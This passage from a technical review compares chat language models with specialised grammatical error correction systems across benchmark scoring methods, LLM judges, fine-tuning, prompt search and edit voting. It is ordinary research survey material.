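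## How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Researchers have argued since 2023 that the benchmarks underrate chat models, and they are partly right. The standard scores miss many acceptable corrections, which penalises models that rewrite freely more than cautious ones. But the benchmarks underrate specialised systems too, and most alternative scores don't measure whether a change was needed. The size of the gap in English depends on which scoring method is used.

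### Weighting precision and recall equally

F0.5 gives more weight to precision than to recall, which lowers the scores of models that make many edits. The table also includes F1 scores, which weight the two equally, calculated from the figures Omelianchuk and colleagues published in 2024.

| System | CoNLL-2014 F0.5 | CoNLL-2014 F1 | BEA-dev F0.5 | BEA-dev F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 58.2 | 57.1 | 43.0 | 43.7 |
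| GECToR-2024 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 47.2 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 67.9 | 57.4 | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 67.5 | 62.9 | 58.6 | 55.6 |

On CoNLL-2014, GECToR-2024's 7.8-point lead becomes a 1.1-point lead for GPT-4. On BEA-dev, GECToR-2024 stays 3.5 points ahead, and GPT-4 would match it only if recall counted about 1.3 times as much as precision. T5 has higher precision and higher recall than GPT-4 on both test sets, so it scores higher under any weighting of the two.

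The recalculation is also a little unfair to GECToR, because its developers tuned it for F0.5. Without the two settings that made the 2020 version more cautious, its F1 on CoNLL-2014 would have been 57.1 instead of 52.9, the same as GPT-4's. GECToR-2024 could probably recover some points in the same way.

The right weighting of precision and recall depends on who is using the corrections. Favouring precision makes sense for learners, who often can't tell a bad suggestion from a good one and may learn the wrong lesson from it. Recall matters more for professional editors, who can quickly reject a bad suggestion but have to reread the whole text to find an error the tool missed. Software that changes text without the user's approval needs high precision whoever is using it.

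There is less evidence for the exact figure of 0.5. *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?* (Rozovskaya and Roth, 2021) justifies it partly by a 2015 study in which F0.5 matched human ratings better than equal weighting did. But *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that later work found problems with that study's ratings and cast doubt on many conclusions drawn from them.

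### References made from the system's own output

Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that even short sentences have more than 1,000 valid corrections on average, so a test set with one or two references misses nearly all of them. Choshen and Abend (2018) argued in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* that adding more references helps only a little, because so many of the valid corrections are rare. They also found that having too few references rewards systems for leaving errors alone, even when they could have corrected them. In 2023, T5 stayed well ahead of ChatGPT even with ten sets of corrections.

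Rozovskaya and Roth tried a different kind of reference, which they call the closest gold. An annotator creates it by correcting the system's output rather than the learner's sentence, changing only what is still wrong. In one of their examples, a learner wrote that *the actors had a great performance*, and the ordinary reference has *gave a great performance*. One of the system's suggestions, *the actors performed very well*, does not match the ordinary reference, but the annotator found nothing wrong with it. The suggestion therefore became its own reference, and all its edits counted as correct.

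They used a translation-style specialised system from 2020 and 100 sentences each from BEA-2019 and CoNLL-2014. The system produces a ranked list of possible corrections, and the researchers scored the first, second, fifth and tenth. These are the results for the first and tenth:

| Test set | Correction | Edits made | F0.5, ordinary reference | F0.5, closest gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEA-2019 | First | 125 | 58.4 | 77.8 |
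| BEA-2019 | Tenth | 220 | 34.9 | 71.3 |
| CoNLL-2014 | First | 156 | 55.9 | 73.0 |
| CoNLL-2014 | Tenth | 266 | 37.6 | 71.4 |

Scoring against the ordinary references underrated the system's first choices by 17 to 19 points and its tenth choices by 34 to 36. The tenth choices look rather like a chat model's corrections. They contain far more edits than the first choices, more of those edits change word choice, and their precision against the ordinary references was below 40. If this scoring underrates chat models to a similar extent, much of their shortfall on these tests comes from the references.

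However, a closest gold can't show whether a change was necessary. The eager system from the hotel example corrected all three errors but also replaced *possibility*, *know* and *like*. Its F0.5 would rise from 0.56 to 1.00, because an annotator would find nothing left to correct. The cautious system, which missed one article, would stay at 0.91. If it also swapped three acceptable words for synonyms, its score would rise to 0.96, because the synonyms would count as correct edits.

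Another of Rozovskaya and Roth's measures avoids this problem. They counted the edits that an annotator still had to make to the system's output. On BEA-2019, the first choices needed 86 edits and the tenth choices needed 87. On CoNLL-2014, the figures were 130 and 142. The tenth choices on BEA-2019 contained 95 more edits than the first choices but still needed about the same number of corrections. Either many of the extra edits were unnecessary, or they introduced about as many errors as they removed.

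### Letting a language model write the references

Annotators have to write a new closest gold for every system, which is expensive. In *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, Rozovskaya and Roth (2026) prompted a language model to write it instead. Scores based on these references correlated well with scores based on human closest golds, while the standard scores showed little or no correlation. The researchers then compared GPT-4 with specialised systems on 14 benchmarks in 12 languages, using references written by Claude and Llama. GPT-4 scored higher in almost all the languages.

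This result is the most direct challenge so far to the finding that chat models fall short. However, it combines 12 languages, and English is probably the hardest of them for a chat model to win in, because specialised systems have the most training data there. The method also shares a weakness with human closest golds, because it credits systems for changes that are acceptable but unnecessary.

Östling, Kurfalı and Caines (2025), in *LLM-based post-editing as reference-free GEC evaluation*, tested a similar method on English. They gave language models a learner's sentence and a system's correction of it, asked them to correct any remaining problems, and measured how much of the text changed, with less change giving a better score. For nine of the ten models, the scores for whole systems correlated with human ratings at 0.95 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

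As a control, the researchers also had eight of the models correct the learner's sentence without seeing the system's output, and used these corrections as ordinary references. The correlations fell to between -0.64 and 0.05. Since the same models wrote the references in both cases, the benefit came from starting with the system's output.

However, on Swedish texts, where human edits were available for comparison, the language models changed somewhat more than the human did and left far fewer sentences untouched. A model that edits this heavily will tend to mark down a correction that keeps a learner's plain but acceptable wording. It may also give higher scores to output from a chat model, which already uses the phrasing that such models favour.

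### Errors in the references

Some references are wrong. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) report finding this by accident while preparing BEA-dev for language models. The standard files have spaces around punctuation, so the researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama to restore normal spacing in the human-corrected sentences. Llama also changed the text in 6.5% of cases.

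The researchers checked all 284 of these sentences by hand. Llama's change was needed in 81% of them, usually because the human annotator had missed an error, and in 13% Llama had made a mistake. At least 5.2% of the examples in BEA-dev are therefore wrongly annotated. The true share could be higher, because they checked only the sentences that Llama had changed.

A system loses precision when it corrects an error the annotator missed, and this hurts systems more if they make many edits. The two main training sets contain similar annotation mistakes (in at least 4.9% of examples in the BEA-2019 training set and an estimated 6.0% in FCE), so specialised systems may have learned to overlook some of the same errors as the annotators.

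The effect on the gap is probably small. The 5.2% amounts to 229 sentences. The reference must contain at least 2,800 edits, one for each sentence with an error, and GPT-4 made about 61 unmatched edits for every 100 in the reference, so it made at least 1,700 in total. Even if GPT-4 had corrected one missed error in each of the 229 sentences, those corrections would account for only about 13% of its unmatched edits.

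### Asking which correction is better

Labib and colleagues took 1,730 of a model's corrections that differed from the reference and used two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether each correction was better than the reference, worse, or equally valid. When the two models' judgements differed, two people with experience of annotating corrections decided, without knowing which version was the reference.

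The model's correction was judged better than the reference in 35.6% of cases and worse in 26.2%, and the two were judged equal in the other 38.2%. The model's correction was therefore at least as good as the reference in about 74% of the cases that the standard score counts against it.

The corrections in this study came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on learner writing. It scored 66.0 on BEA-dev, 20 points more than GPT-4o did with a prompt alone. The prompted model makes many more unmatched edits, and nobody judged those. The study shows that the benchmarks underrate a very good specialised system, not that they underrate chat models in particular, so better scoring would raise the scores of both.

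The two kinds of judge also gave quite different verdicts. The breakdown below assumes that the paper's percentages for the language models are shares of all 1,730 cases.

| Decided by | Cases | Model's version better | Reference better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models in agreement | 1,113 | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| People | 617 | 13% | 18% | 69% |

The language models' judgments clearly favoured the model's version, while the human judges usually saw no difference and slightly preferred the reference. This doesn't prove that the language models were biased, because people judged only the cases on which the language models disagreed, which were presumably the closest ones. The paper also reports 82% agreement between the language models and human experts. But the model's overall lead comes entirely from cases that the language models decided alone.

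### Language models as judges

If language models could judge corrections reliably, researchers would not need references. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction*, tested how well they judge using SEEDA, a collection of human comparisons between corrections of CoNLL-2014 sentences. They had GPT-4 score each correction and checked whether the scores put pairs of corrections in the same order as people did.

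With a prompt that emphasised fluency, GPT-4's judgements had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.662 with people's. This measure is 1 when the judge orders every pair as people do and -1 when it reverses every pair, so 0.662 means agreement on about 83% of pairs. ERRANT scored 0.310 on the same comparisons.

The standard scores matched human ratings much less closely once the comparison included free rewrites. For whole systems, ERRANT's correlation with human ratings was 0.70 across 12 sets of corrections. It fell to -0.50 when Kobayashi and colleagues added two sets of fluent rewrites, one by a human and the other apparently by GPT-3.5. People liked the rewrites, but ERRANT scored them low. Two unusual sets can distort a correlation across only 14, but the rank correlation also fell, from 0.67 to 0.05. The correlation for GPT-4's scores stayed above 0.97.

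Newer judges have improved little on GPT-4. In *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report rank correlations of 0.63 for GPT-5, 0.60 for GPT-4 and 0.13 for ERRANT on individual sentences, with the rewrites included. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on SEEDA's human comparisons, reached 0.62.

A judge's scores can match human ratings without any comparison between the correction and the original. Östling and colleagues gave a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 only the systems' output, without the learner's sentences, and its scores still had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ratings of whole systems. Zhan and colleagues combined an edit-based score with a GPT-2 fluency score and looked for the weighting that best matched human ratings. With the rewrites included, the best linear combination for matching ratings of whole systems put all the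 weight on fluency. A measure based only on fluency can't detect a change of meaning or show whether the original wording was already fine.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a smaller judge, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with people. It did so on 72% of comparisons between a rewrite and a conventional correction, 55% of those between two conventional corrections, and 53% of those between two rewrites. The judge generally preferred rewrites, as people did, but was much worse at picking the better of two corrections of the same kind. Ryu and colleagues warn against treating fluency alone as evidence of a good correction.

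Whether general models or specialised systems score higher can depend on the automatic measure. Labib and colleagues scored the same BEA-dev output with ERRANT and with two older measures that need no reference, IMPARA and the Scribendi Score. IMPARA uses small language models to estimate a correction's quality and its similarity to the original. The Scribendi Score mainly uses GPT-2 to check whether the correction is more probable than the original sentence, with limits on how much the text may change.

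| System | ERRANT F0.5 | IMPARA | Scribendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 45.9 | 75.6 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 49.3 | 77.5 | 59.8 |
| GECToR | 56.3 | 70.6 | 40.4 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 58.6 | 76.3 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 66.0 | 77.7 | 51.9 |

Both prompted models rank last under ERRANT and first under Scribendi. Labib and colleagues attribute the Scribendi result to a penalty for extensive corrections, but such a penalty should have lowered the score of prompted GPT-4o, the least precise system in the table. It seems more likely that the result arises because Scribendi favours text to which GPT-2 assigns a high probability.

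These measures are also open to manipulation. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) designed systems to exploit three trained measures, including IMPARA and Scribendi, and language-model judges. These systems scored higher than the best genuine correctors.

### Valid alternatives and unnecessary changes

An acceptable edit can fail to match the reference for two reasons. It may repair a real error in a way the annotator didn't choose, as *performed very well* does, or it may change wording that was already correct, as ChatGPT did when it replaced *chances* with *opportunities*. Zhan and colleagues separate the two kinds of edit in their measure and allow a different penalty for each. They count either kind as valid if it makes the sentence more fluent, but reject synonyms that don't improve it.

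The shortage of references makes the scores unfair only to the first kind of edit. A minimal-edit benchmark is meant to penalise the second kind, although the people who rated corrections in 2023 generally preferred the rewrites. Katinskaia and Yangarber, who think the standard scores underrate GPT-3.5, also warn that a model could turn the input into a coherent sentence with little connection to what the writer meant.

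The BEA-dev sentences in which the annotators found no error are a fairly clean way to measure unnecessary changes. Apart from the few errors that the annotators missed, these sentences contain nothing to repair, so an edit to one of them can't be an alternative repair. None of the studies that argue the benchmarks underrate chat models appears to report how often a prompted model edits these sentences.

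## Fine-tuning general models for correction

General models that do poorly with a plain instruction do well after fine-tuning on corrected learner writing. In the studies that scored the same model before and after, fine-tuning raised F0.5 by 16 to 34 points, largely because the models stopped making changes that the annotators hadn't made. Their earlier low scores came mostly from not knowing the annotators' conventions rather than from poor knowledge of English.

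### The same models before and after training

In 2024 Omelianchuk and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2 chat both with a plain instruction and after fine-tuning. Labib and colleagues did the same in 2026 with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

| Model | Test set | F0.5, prompted | F0.5, fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters | CoNLL-2014 | 43.7 | 67.2 | 23.5 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | BEA-dev | 21.0 | 55.3 | 34.3 |
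| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | CoNLL-2014 | 50.4 | 67.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | BEA-dev | 32.7 | 56.4 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | BEA-dev | 48.3 | 64.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | BEA-dev | 45.9 | 66.0 | 20.1 |

Based on its precision and recall, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 made about 147 edits before fine-tuning for every 100 in the BEA-dev reference, of which 45 matched, and about 77 afterwards, of which 46 matched. The number of matching edits barely changed, but the number of other edits fell by about 70%. The smaller Llama 2 also gained 12 points of recall, so after fine-tuning it made more of the annotators' corrections as well as fewer other edits.

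Omelianchuk and colleagues report fine-tuning their models for only 1,000 to 1,200 weight updates of eight examples each, or fewer than 10,000 sentence pairs. That is very little data for learning English grammar, so the models had presumably learned most of it before fine-tuning.

Part of each gain could come from a weak baseline, such as the short instruction that the Llama 2 models received. A comparison across two studies is less open to this objection because its baseline used a careful prompt. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 59.5 on BEA-test with Goto and colleagues' prompt, and 77.4 after Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned it.

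### Training on sentences that need no correction

Developers of earlier neural systems commonly removed error-free sentences from the training data to stop the models copying too much of their input. Staruch and colleagues reasoned that chat models copy too little and might need more error-free sentences.

A correction pair can also provide a second training example. For instance, the pair *Alice have a cat* and *Alice has a cat* yields one in which *Alice has a cat* is both the input and the right answer. This teaches the model to leave a sentence unchanged if a learner wrote it and an annotator accepted it, even if a native speaker would have phrased it differently.

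To test the idea, they fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on three versions of the FCE and BEA-2019 training data. The first three score columns are for BEA-dev, and the last is for JFLEG's development set:

| Training data | Share of sentences with errors | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | JFLEG GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 100% | 60.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 58.2 |
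| Original data | 65–69% | 69.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 58.7 |
| Corrected sentences added as their own targets | 40–41% | 71.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 | 58.2 |

Most of the benefit came from keeping the error-free sentences. This reduced the model's unmatched edits from about 38 to 26 per 100 reference edits, and its matched edits by fewer than two. The added copies removed about four more unmatched edits but also nearly four matched ones, so they raised F0.5 by only 0.7 points. The errors-only model also trained on about a third fewer sentences, which may explain some of the difference.

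Staruch and colleagues then changed the order of the training data:

1. The model trains on FCE, with or without the added copies.
2. It trains on the BEA-2019 sentences that contain errors.
3. It trains on the BEA-2019 sentences that contain none, roughly 10,600 of them, at a much lower learning rate.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In the last step the right answer is always to copy the input, so a high rate would teach the model to do nothing. The researchers tried several values, with these results on the two development sets when FCE included the added copies:

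| Learning rate in the last step | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | JFLEG GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 65.1 | 58.3 | 63.6 | 58.6 |
| 0.0000002 | 69.2 | 56.4 | 66.2 | 58.7 |
| 0.0000003 | 73.5 | 50.1 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| 0.0000004 | 76.7 | 43.5 | 66.6 | 56.2 |
| 0.0000005 | 78.9 | 31.8 | 60.9 | 52.9 |

The rate controls how cautiously the model corrects, much as GECToR's two settings did, but it has to be set during training. Raising it from the best value to the highest one lowered recall by 18 points, and Staruch and colleagues warn that anyone using another model or dataset would have to tune it again.

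On BEA-test, the 9-billion-parameter model trained in this order scored 77.41. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained once with the same settings, scored 78.70, with a precision of 82.3 and a recall of 67.0. On CoNLL-2014, the larger model scored slightly lower than the smaller one (68.89 against 69.24), possibly because the reused learning rate led it to make too few corrections.

The new order's advantage over the added copies was inconsistent. It scored 0.3 points higher on BEA-dev and 3.3 points higher on BEA-test, but 0.2 points lower on CoNLL-2014. Staruch and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for the highest F0.5 could count as overfitting to one test and one metric. They add that correction styles differ with users' needs, so a developer may want to fit a particular style.

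### Giving edits more weight

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on one right answer for each sentence. Preference optimisation uses two answers, one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better one more probable relative to the other. Two corrections of a learner's sentence usually share most of their words, and much of the comparison therefore concerns words that do not distinguish them.

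In 2025, Jiehao Liang and colleagues introduced edit-wise preference optimisation, which gives more weight to the words that belong to edits. If one version of the hotel sentence kept *know* and the other replaced it with *meet*, the method would give that replacement more weight than the words that both versions copy from the learner.

In Staruch and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way scored 70.26 on CoNLL-2014, with a precision of 76.7 and a recall of 52.6. This was the highest single-model score in the comparison on that test, about a point above the scores of their own Gemma 2 models. On BEA-test, the Mistral model scored 75.91, nearly three points below the larger Gemma 2. The two methods used different base models, so these scores can't show which method is better.

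### Over-correcting on purpose

Park and colleagues trained a small model to revise a chat model's over-corrected text. To produce that text, they modified Fang and colleagues' 2023 prompt, removing the request to preserve the sentence structure and telling GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it could. On BEA-dev, these changes raised recall from 51.7 to 54.8 and lowered precision from 52.8 to 48.2.

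The learner's sentence and the over-corrected version then went into a 770-million-parameter T5 model, which wrote the final correction. Park and colleagues trained it with two kinds of target:

- the annotator's correction, which teaches the model to undo needless changes and also to fix errors that GPT-3.5 missed
- a "recovered" version, which keeps GPT-3.5's changes where they match the annotator's and restores the learner's wording everywhere else

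The recovered version can still contain errors, since it leaves out any correction that GPT-3.5 failed to make. Its purpose is to make the small model practise trimming. These are the BEA-test results:

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told to over-correct | 51.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| T5, annotator's targets only | 73.9 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| T5, recovered targets only | 78.2 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
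| T5, both kinds mixed | 78.0 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

The mixed version's recall was less than two points below GPT-3.5's, and its precision was 26 points higher. Its score varied by only about 0.1 over three training runs. Fang and colleagues had measured 72.0 for a T5 of the same size working alone. But the method didn't help on CoNLL-2014, where it scored 65.1, compared with 66.8 for Fang and colleagues' T5.

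Park and colleagues also asked chat models to remove the excess edits. They gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo the original sentence, the over-corrected version and a cautious version from a small fine-tuned T5, with tags around every change, and told them to avoid both over-correction and under-correction. Recall rose, but precision and F0.5 fell. The stronger GPT-4 Turbo did worse than GPT-4o mini. Both models are old, but the result fits the pattern in the matched pairs, because a small model with training could pick out the edits the annotators would keep and much larger models without that training could not.

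### The best trained scores

| System | Type | CoNLL-2014 | BEA-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters (2021) | Single | 68.75 | 75.88 |
| Mistral, edit-wise preference optimisation (2025) | Single | 70.26 | 75.91 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters (2025) | Single | 68.89 | 78.70 |
| Over-correction and trimming (2025) | Two models in sequence | 65.1 | 75.7 |
| Seven-model vote (2024) | Ensemble | 71.8 | 81.4 |
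| Second vote, including GPT-4's choices (2024) | Ensemble | 72.8 | 81.1 |

In September 2026 Karpo and Chernodub still listed 70.26 and 78.70 as the best scores for fine-tuned single models. The ensemble records of 72.8 and 81.4 date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published higher ones since. Park and colleagues came close on BEA-test, scoring 81.2 by adding their models to the 2022 ESC combination. A version with only four models scored 80.0, compared with 79.9 for the original six.

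The University of Cambridge's *Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task* page announced in January 2026 that scoring for BEA-test had moved to a new platform and now uses version 3.0.0 of ERRANT. Karpo and Chernodub describe the effect on scores as negligible, but the change matters when comparing very close scores. The fine-tuned record of 78.70 predates the change, and Gemini 3.1-Pro's prompted score of 78.32 came after it.

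Labib and colleagues concluded that ensembles no longer help. They combined the fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with a prompted DeepSeek-V3, and the best combination scored 66.2 on BEA-dev, against 66.0 for GPT-4o alone. Adding GECToR and T5 to GPT-4o gave 66.5. Neither gain was statistically significant. They attributed this to the models' similarity, since the two fine-tuned models' success rates across error types correlated at 0.947.

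That correlation only means that the same types of error were easy or hard for both models. Each could still have corrected a different half of the wrong verbs. The voting method may also be to blame, because Labib and colleagues seem to have voted on whole corrected sentences, and one of the three models they combined had no training in correction. Omelianchuk and colleagues voted on individual edits. They combined just three fine-tuned models and scored 80.0 on BEA-test, where the best single model of the three scored 74.1.

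A better way of combining systems could still improve scores considerably. Omelianchuk and colleagues calculated that if a perfect judge picked only the right edits from their seven systems, F0.5 on BEA-dev would rise from 62.9 to 87.4. Recall would still be only 58.2, so this procedure would miss about two-fifths of the annotators' corrections.

Scores on BEA-dev probably overstate the newest models' performance. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 4.3 points higher than the seven-model vote on BEA-dev, but 4.0 points lower on BEA-test. Staruch and colleagues chose their learning rate on BEA-dev and had repaired some of its references, which may explain part of the reversal. Recent models may also have been trained on BEA-dev's public references before any fine-tuning. Labib and colleagues present their GPT-4o as the new state of the art, but they report no BEA-test score for it.

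### What the training costs

Fine-tuning needs corrected sentences, but perhaps fewer than researchers once thought. In 2024 Omelianchuk and colleagues could not get any single model to score above about 75 on BEA-test, and small models did nearly as well as large ones. They suspected that a shortage of high-quality data was limiting English correction more than model size was.

Staruch and colleagues passed that ceiling a year later with only about 63,000 training sentences, compared with 2.4 million in cLang-8. The choice of base model made a large difference. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in the same way as Gemma 2, it scored 72.69 on BEA-test, almost five points below the smaller but newer Gemma. In another experiment, which used the same training data for each model, the BEA-dev scores were 54.0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, 59.4 for the 3-billion-parameter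 Llama 3.2 and 66.3 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

Better data may still help. Zhan and colleagues generated alternative corrections for training sentences, kept those their validity checker accepted, and found that systems improved clearly when retrained on the larger set. Cleaning the existing annotations helped less. When Staruch and colleagues restored normal spacing and fixed annotation mistakes, F0.5 rose by 0.4 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama, but fell by 0.2 for Gemma.

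Training is quick for anyone with the hardware. Staruch and colleagues trained each of their models in two to three hours on two high-end graphics processors, or four for the 27-billion-parameter version. Running the models takes substantial computing power for as long as they are in use, and the researchers say that many people couldn't run them on their own devices. They suggest using the models to produce training data for smaller ones. GECToR-2024 needs far less computing power to run, but it scores four to six points lower than the two Gemma models on BEA-test.

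A school or company can fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI without having its own hardware, but it then has to send its students' writing to an outside service. Labib and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 can run locally, and it scored only 1.8 points lower than GPT-4o on BEA-dev. They didn't fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 because it required too much computing power. The over-correction method sends every sentence to a commercial model and then to a local one, so it needs both an outside service and local hardware.

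Fine-tuning for small corrections doesn't seem to harm fluency rewriting, at least as JFLEG measures it. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 63.7 on the JFLEG test set after training with the added copies and 62.9 after the reordered training, compared with 62.6 for Goto and colleagues' prompted version. However, systems also gain credit on JFLEG for minimal repairs, which are common in its references.

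Both results are well below the 69.25 that GPT-3.5 reached in 2023 with 64 examples of fluency corrections in its prompt. A chat model can switch to fluency corrections when a user asks. Staruch and colleagues trained and tested their models with a single instruction, which asked for "only minimal changes where necessary", so it is unclear whether the models would still rewrite a clumsy sentence on request.

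## Better prompts and repeated sampling, 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights until it edits much as the annotators did. Since 2025, researchers have achieved much of this effect with unchanged models by spelling out in the prompt what to correct or by discarding some of the model's edits. In 2023, Loem and colleagues got the best prompted score on BEA-test, 57.41, from GPT-3 with 16 examples. By September 2026 the best prompted score was 78.32, just below the 78.70 of Staruch and colleagues' fine-tuned Gemma 2. On CoNLL-2014, the best prompted model is still about three points behind.

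### Letting a model write the prompt

Most earlier studies used prompts that people had written, and kept whichever worked best. Chernodub, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *APIO*, automated the search:

1. A language model receives three learners' sentences with their corrections and writes one instruction based on each pair.
2. The model adds instructions meant to reduce the remaining mistakes and rewords the existing ones. A program also shuffles their order.
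3. The program tests the new lists on sentences from BEA-dev, keeps the best 32 and returns to step 2, for 15 rounds in all.

A list counts as better if the corrections it produces are fewer word changes away from the references. These are the results on BEA-test:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 49.90 | 54.66 |
| Three random examples | 53.01 | 44.50 |
| Three machine-written instructions, no search | 38.72 | 43.37 |
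| Machine-written instructions after the search | 57.07 | 59.40 |

The search raised GPT-4o's score by 16 points, but most of that gain made up for a poor first draft of the prompt. The final list of ten instructions beat the plain instruction by only 4.7 points. Adding three random examples raised the smaller model's score slightly but lowered the larger model's by ten points.

The search also had a slightly different goal from the benchmark. Counting word changes treats a missed error and an unneeded edit as equally bad, whereas F0.5 penalises the unneeded edit more.

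Chernodub and colleagues acknowledge that their result is well below that of fine-tuned ensembles, which they give as 72.80, but that appears to be the 2024 ensemble's score on CoNLL-2014. The best ensemble score on BEA-test was 81.4, so GPT-4o was about 22 points behind, not 13 as their figure implies.

### A direct request for small edits

A newer model did better with a much simpler method. In *Instruction-Following LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Türker and Eryiğit (2026) tested seven models without giving them examples, using a neutral instruction, one asking for minimal edits and one asking for fluency. The minimal-edit instruction reduced over-correction and usually raised precision. In some settings it also raised the recall of the stronger models, so making fewer edits doesn't always mean missing more errors. The fluency instruction often led to broader rewriting, which could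 lower GLEU even where the result might read better.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 67.05 on CoNLL-2014, 64.91 on BEA-test and 66.09 on JFLEG. Its CoNLL-2014 score was one point above GECToR-2024's and half a point below that of the largest T5. Its precision (69.1) and recall (59.8) on that test were also close to T5's (70.9 and 56.5). A chat model with a short instruction had caught up with two strong specialised systems on one of the two main minimal-edit tests.

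On BEA-test it was still eight points behind GECToR-2024. Its recall there was still higher than its precision, as is usual for chat models. Precision was 63.5, and recall, calculated from precision and F0.5, was about 71.

### Voting among eight corrections

Goto and colleagues filtered the model's output instead of changing the prompt. The model corrects the same sentence eight times, with enough randomness for the versions to differ. A program then selects edits by a vote across the eight versions. Specialised ensembles had used the same kind of vote since 2022, but with corrections from different models.

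The method works because there are few ways to repair a missing article, so the same repair tends to appear in most versions. Stylistic changes vary from one version to the next because a sentence can be made more elegant in many ways. When Goto and colleagues sorted Llama 3.1's edits by number of votes, precision tended to rise with the count.

Their sentence about students who *can not* get away from the beach *when the semester start* shows the effect of the threshold. A single answer from Llama 3.1 contained several unneeded changes and a stretch of irrelevant text. The vote gave these results:

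| Votes needed, out of eight | Changes kept |
|---|---|
| 2 | *starts*, *can't*, *the beaches*, *traveling* |
| 4 | *starts*, *can't*, *the beach*, *traveling* |
| 7 | *starts* |

Even the lowest threshold removed the irrelevant text. The reference contains two edits, *starts* and a change from *get away from* to *get over*. At a threshold of four votes, four edits remain and one matches the reference, which gives an F0.5 of 0.28. At seven votes, only the matching edit remains, and F0.5 rises to 0.83. But *get over* received fewer than two votes, so voting could not add it. In other sentences, the higher threshold also removed correct edits.

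The researchers tested three small models and chose each threshold on the matching development set. They also ran their own copies of GECToR and T5. CWEB-G is a test set of website text with far fewer errors than learner essays.

| System | BEA-test P | R | F0.5 | CWEB-G P | R | F0.5 | JFLEG GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, one answer | 58.4 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 29.4 | 63.9 | 33.0 | 62.6 |
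| Gemma 2, vote | 65.0 | 60.3 | 64.0 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 42.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1, one answer | 52.3 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 19.8 | 61.5 | 22.9 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1, vote | 66.9 | 51.5 | 63.1 | 37.9 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3, one answer | 54.8 | 62.9 | 56.3 | 36.0 | 53.5 | 38.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3, vote | 73.8 | 53.7 | 68.7 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 42.9 | 59.8 |
| GECToR, smaller version | 77.3 | 50.9 | 70.0 | 45.6 | 28.9 | 40.8 | 55.3 |
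| GECToR, larger version | 79.3 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 56.1 | 28.3 | 46.9 | 58.9 |
| T5, 0.8 billion parameters | 76.9 | 62.3 | 73.4 | 45.0 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 59.6 |

On BEA-test, the vote brought Qwen3 within 1.3 points of the smaller GECToR and 5.2 points of the larger one. On CWEB-G, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 both overtook the smaller GECToR, but not the larger GECToR or T5.

Website text is hard for chat models because, like advanced learners' writing, it contains few errors. On the website corpus CWEB-G, four out of five of Llama 3.1's edits failed to match the reference. All three models did best there when an edit was kept only if all eight versions contained it. Even then, more than half of the remaining edits didn't match the reference.

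Voting raised scores on JFLEG only a little because its references contain many more changes, including the varied rewording that a strict vote removes. The best thresholds were only one, two or three votes, which left most edits in place. Llama 3.1 was an exception and gained 22 points. Its single answers scored so far below the other models' that the most likely cause is stray text, which the vote would have removed.

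Part of Qwen3's gain on BEA-test may also have come from its single answers being unusually poor on this test, rather than from voting on edits. The researchers tried a simpler method, which keeps whichever of the eight complete corrections agrees best with the others. That alone raised Qwen3's score from 56.3 to 66.2, but it slightly lowered the scores of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

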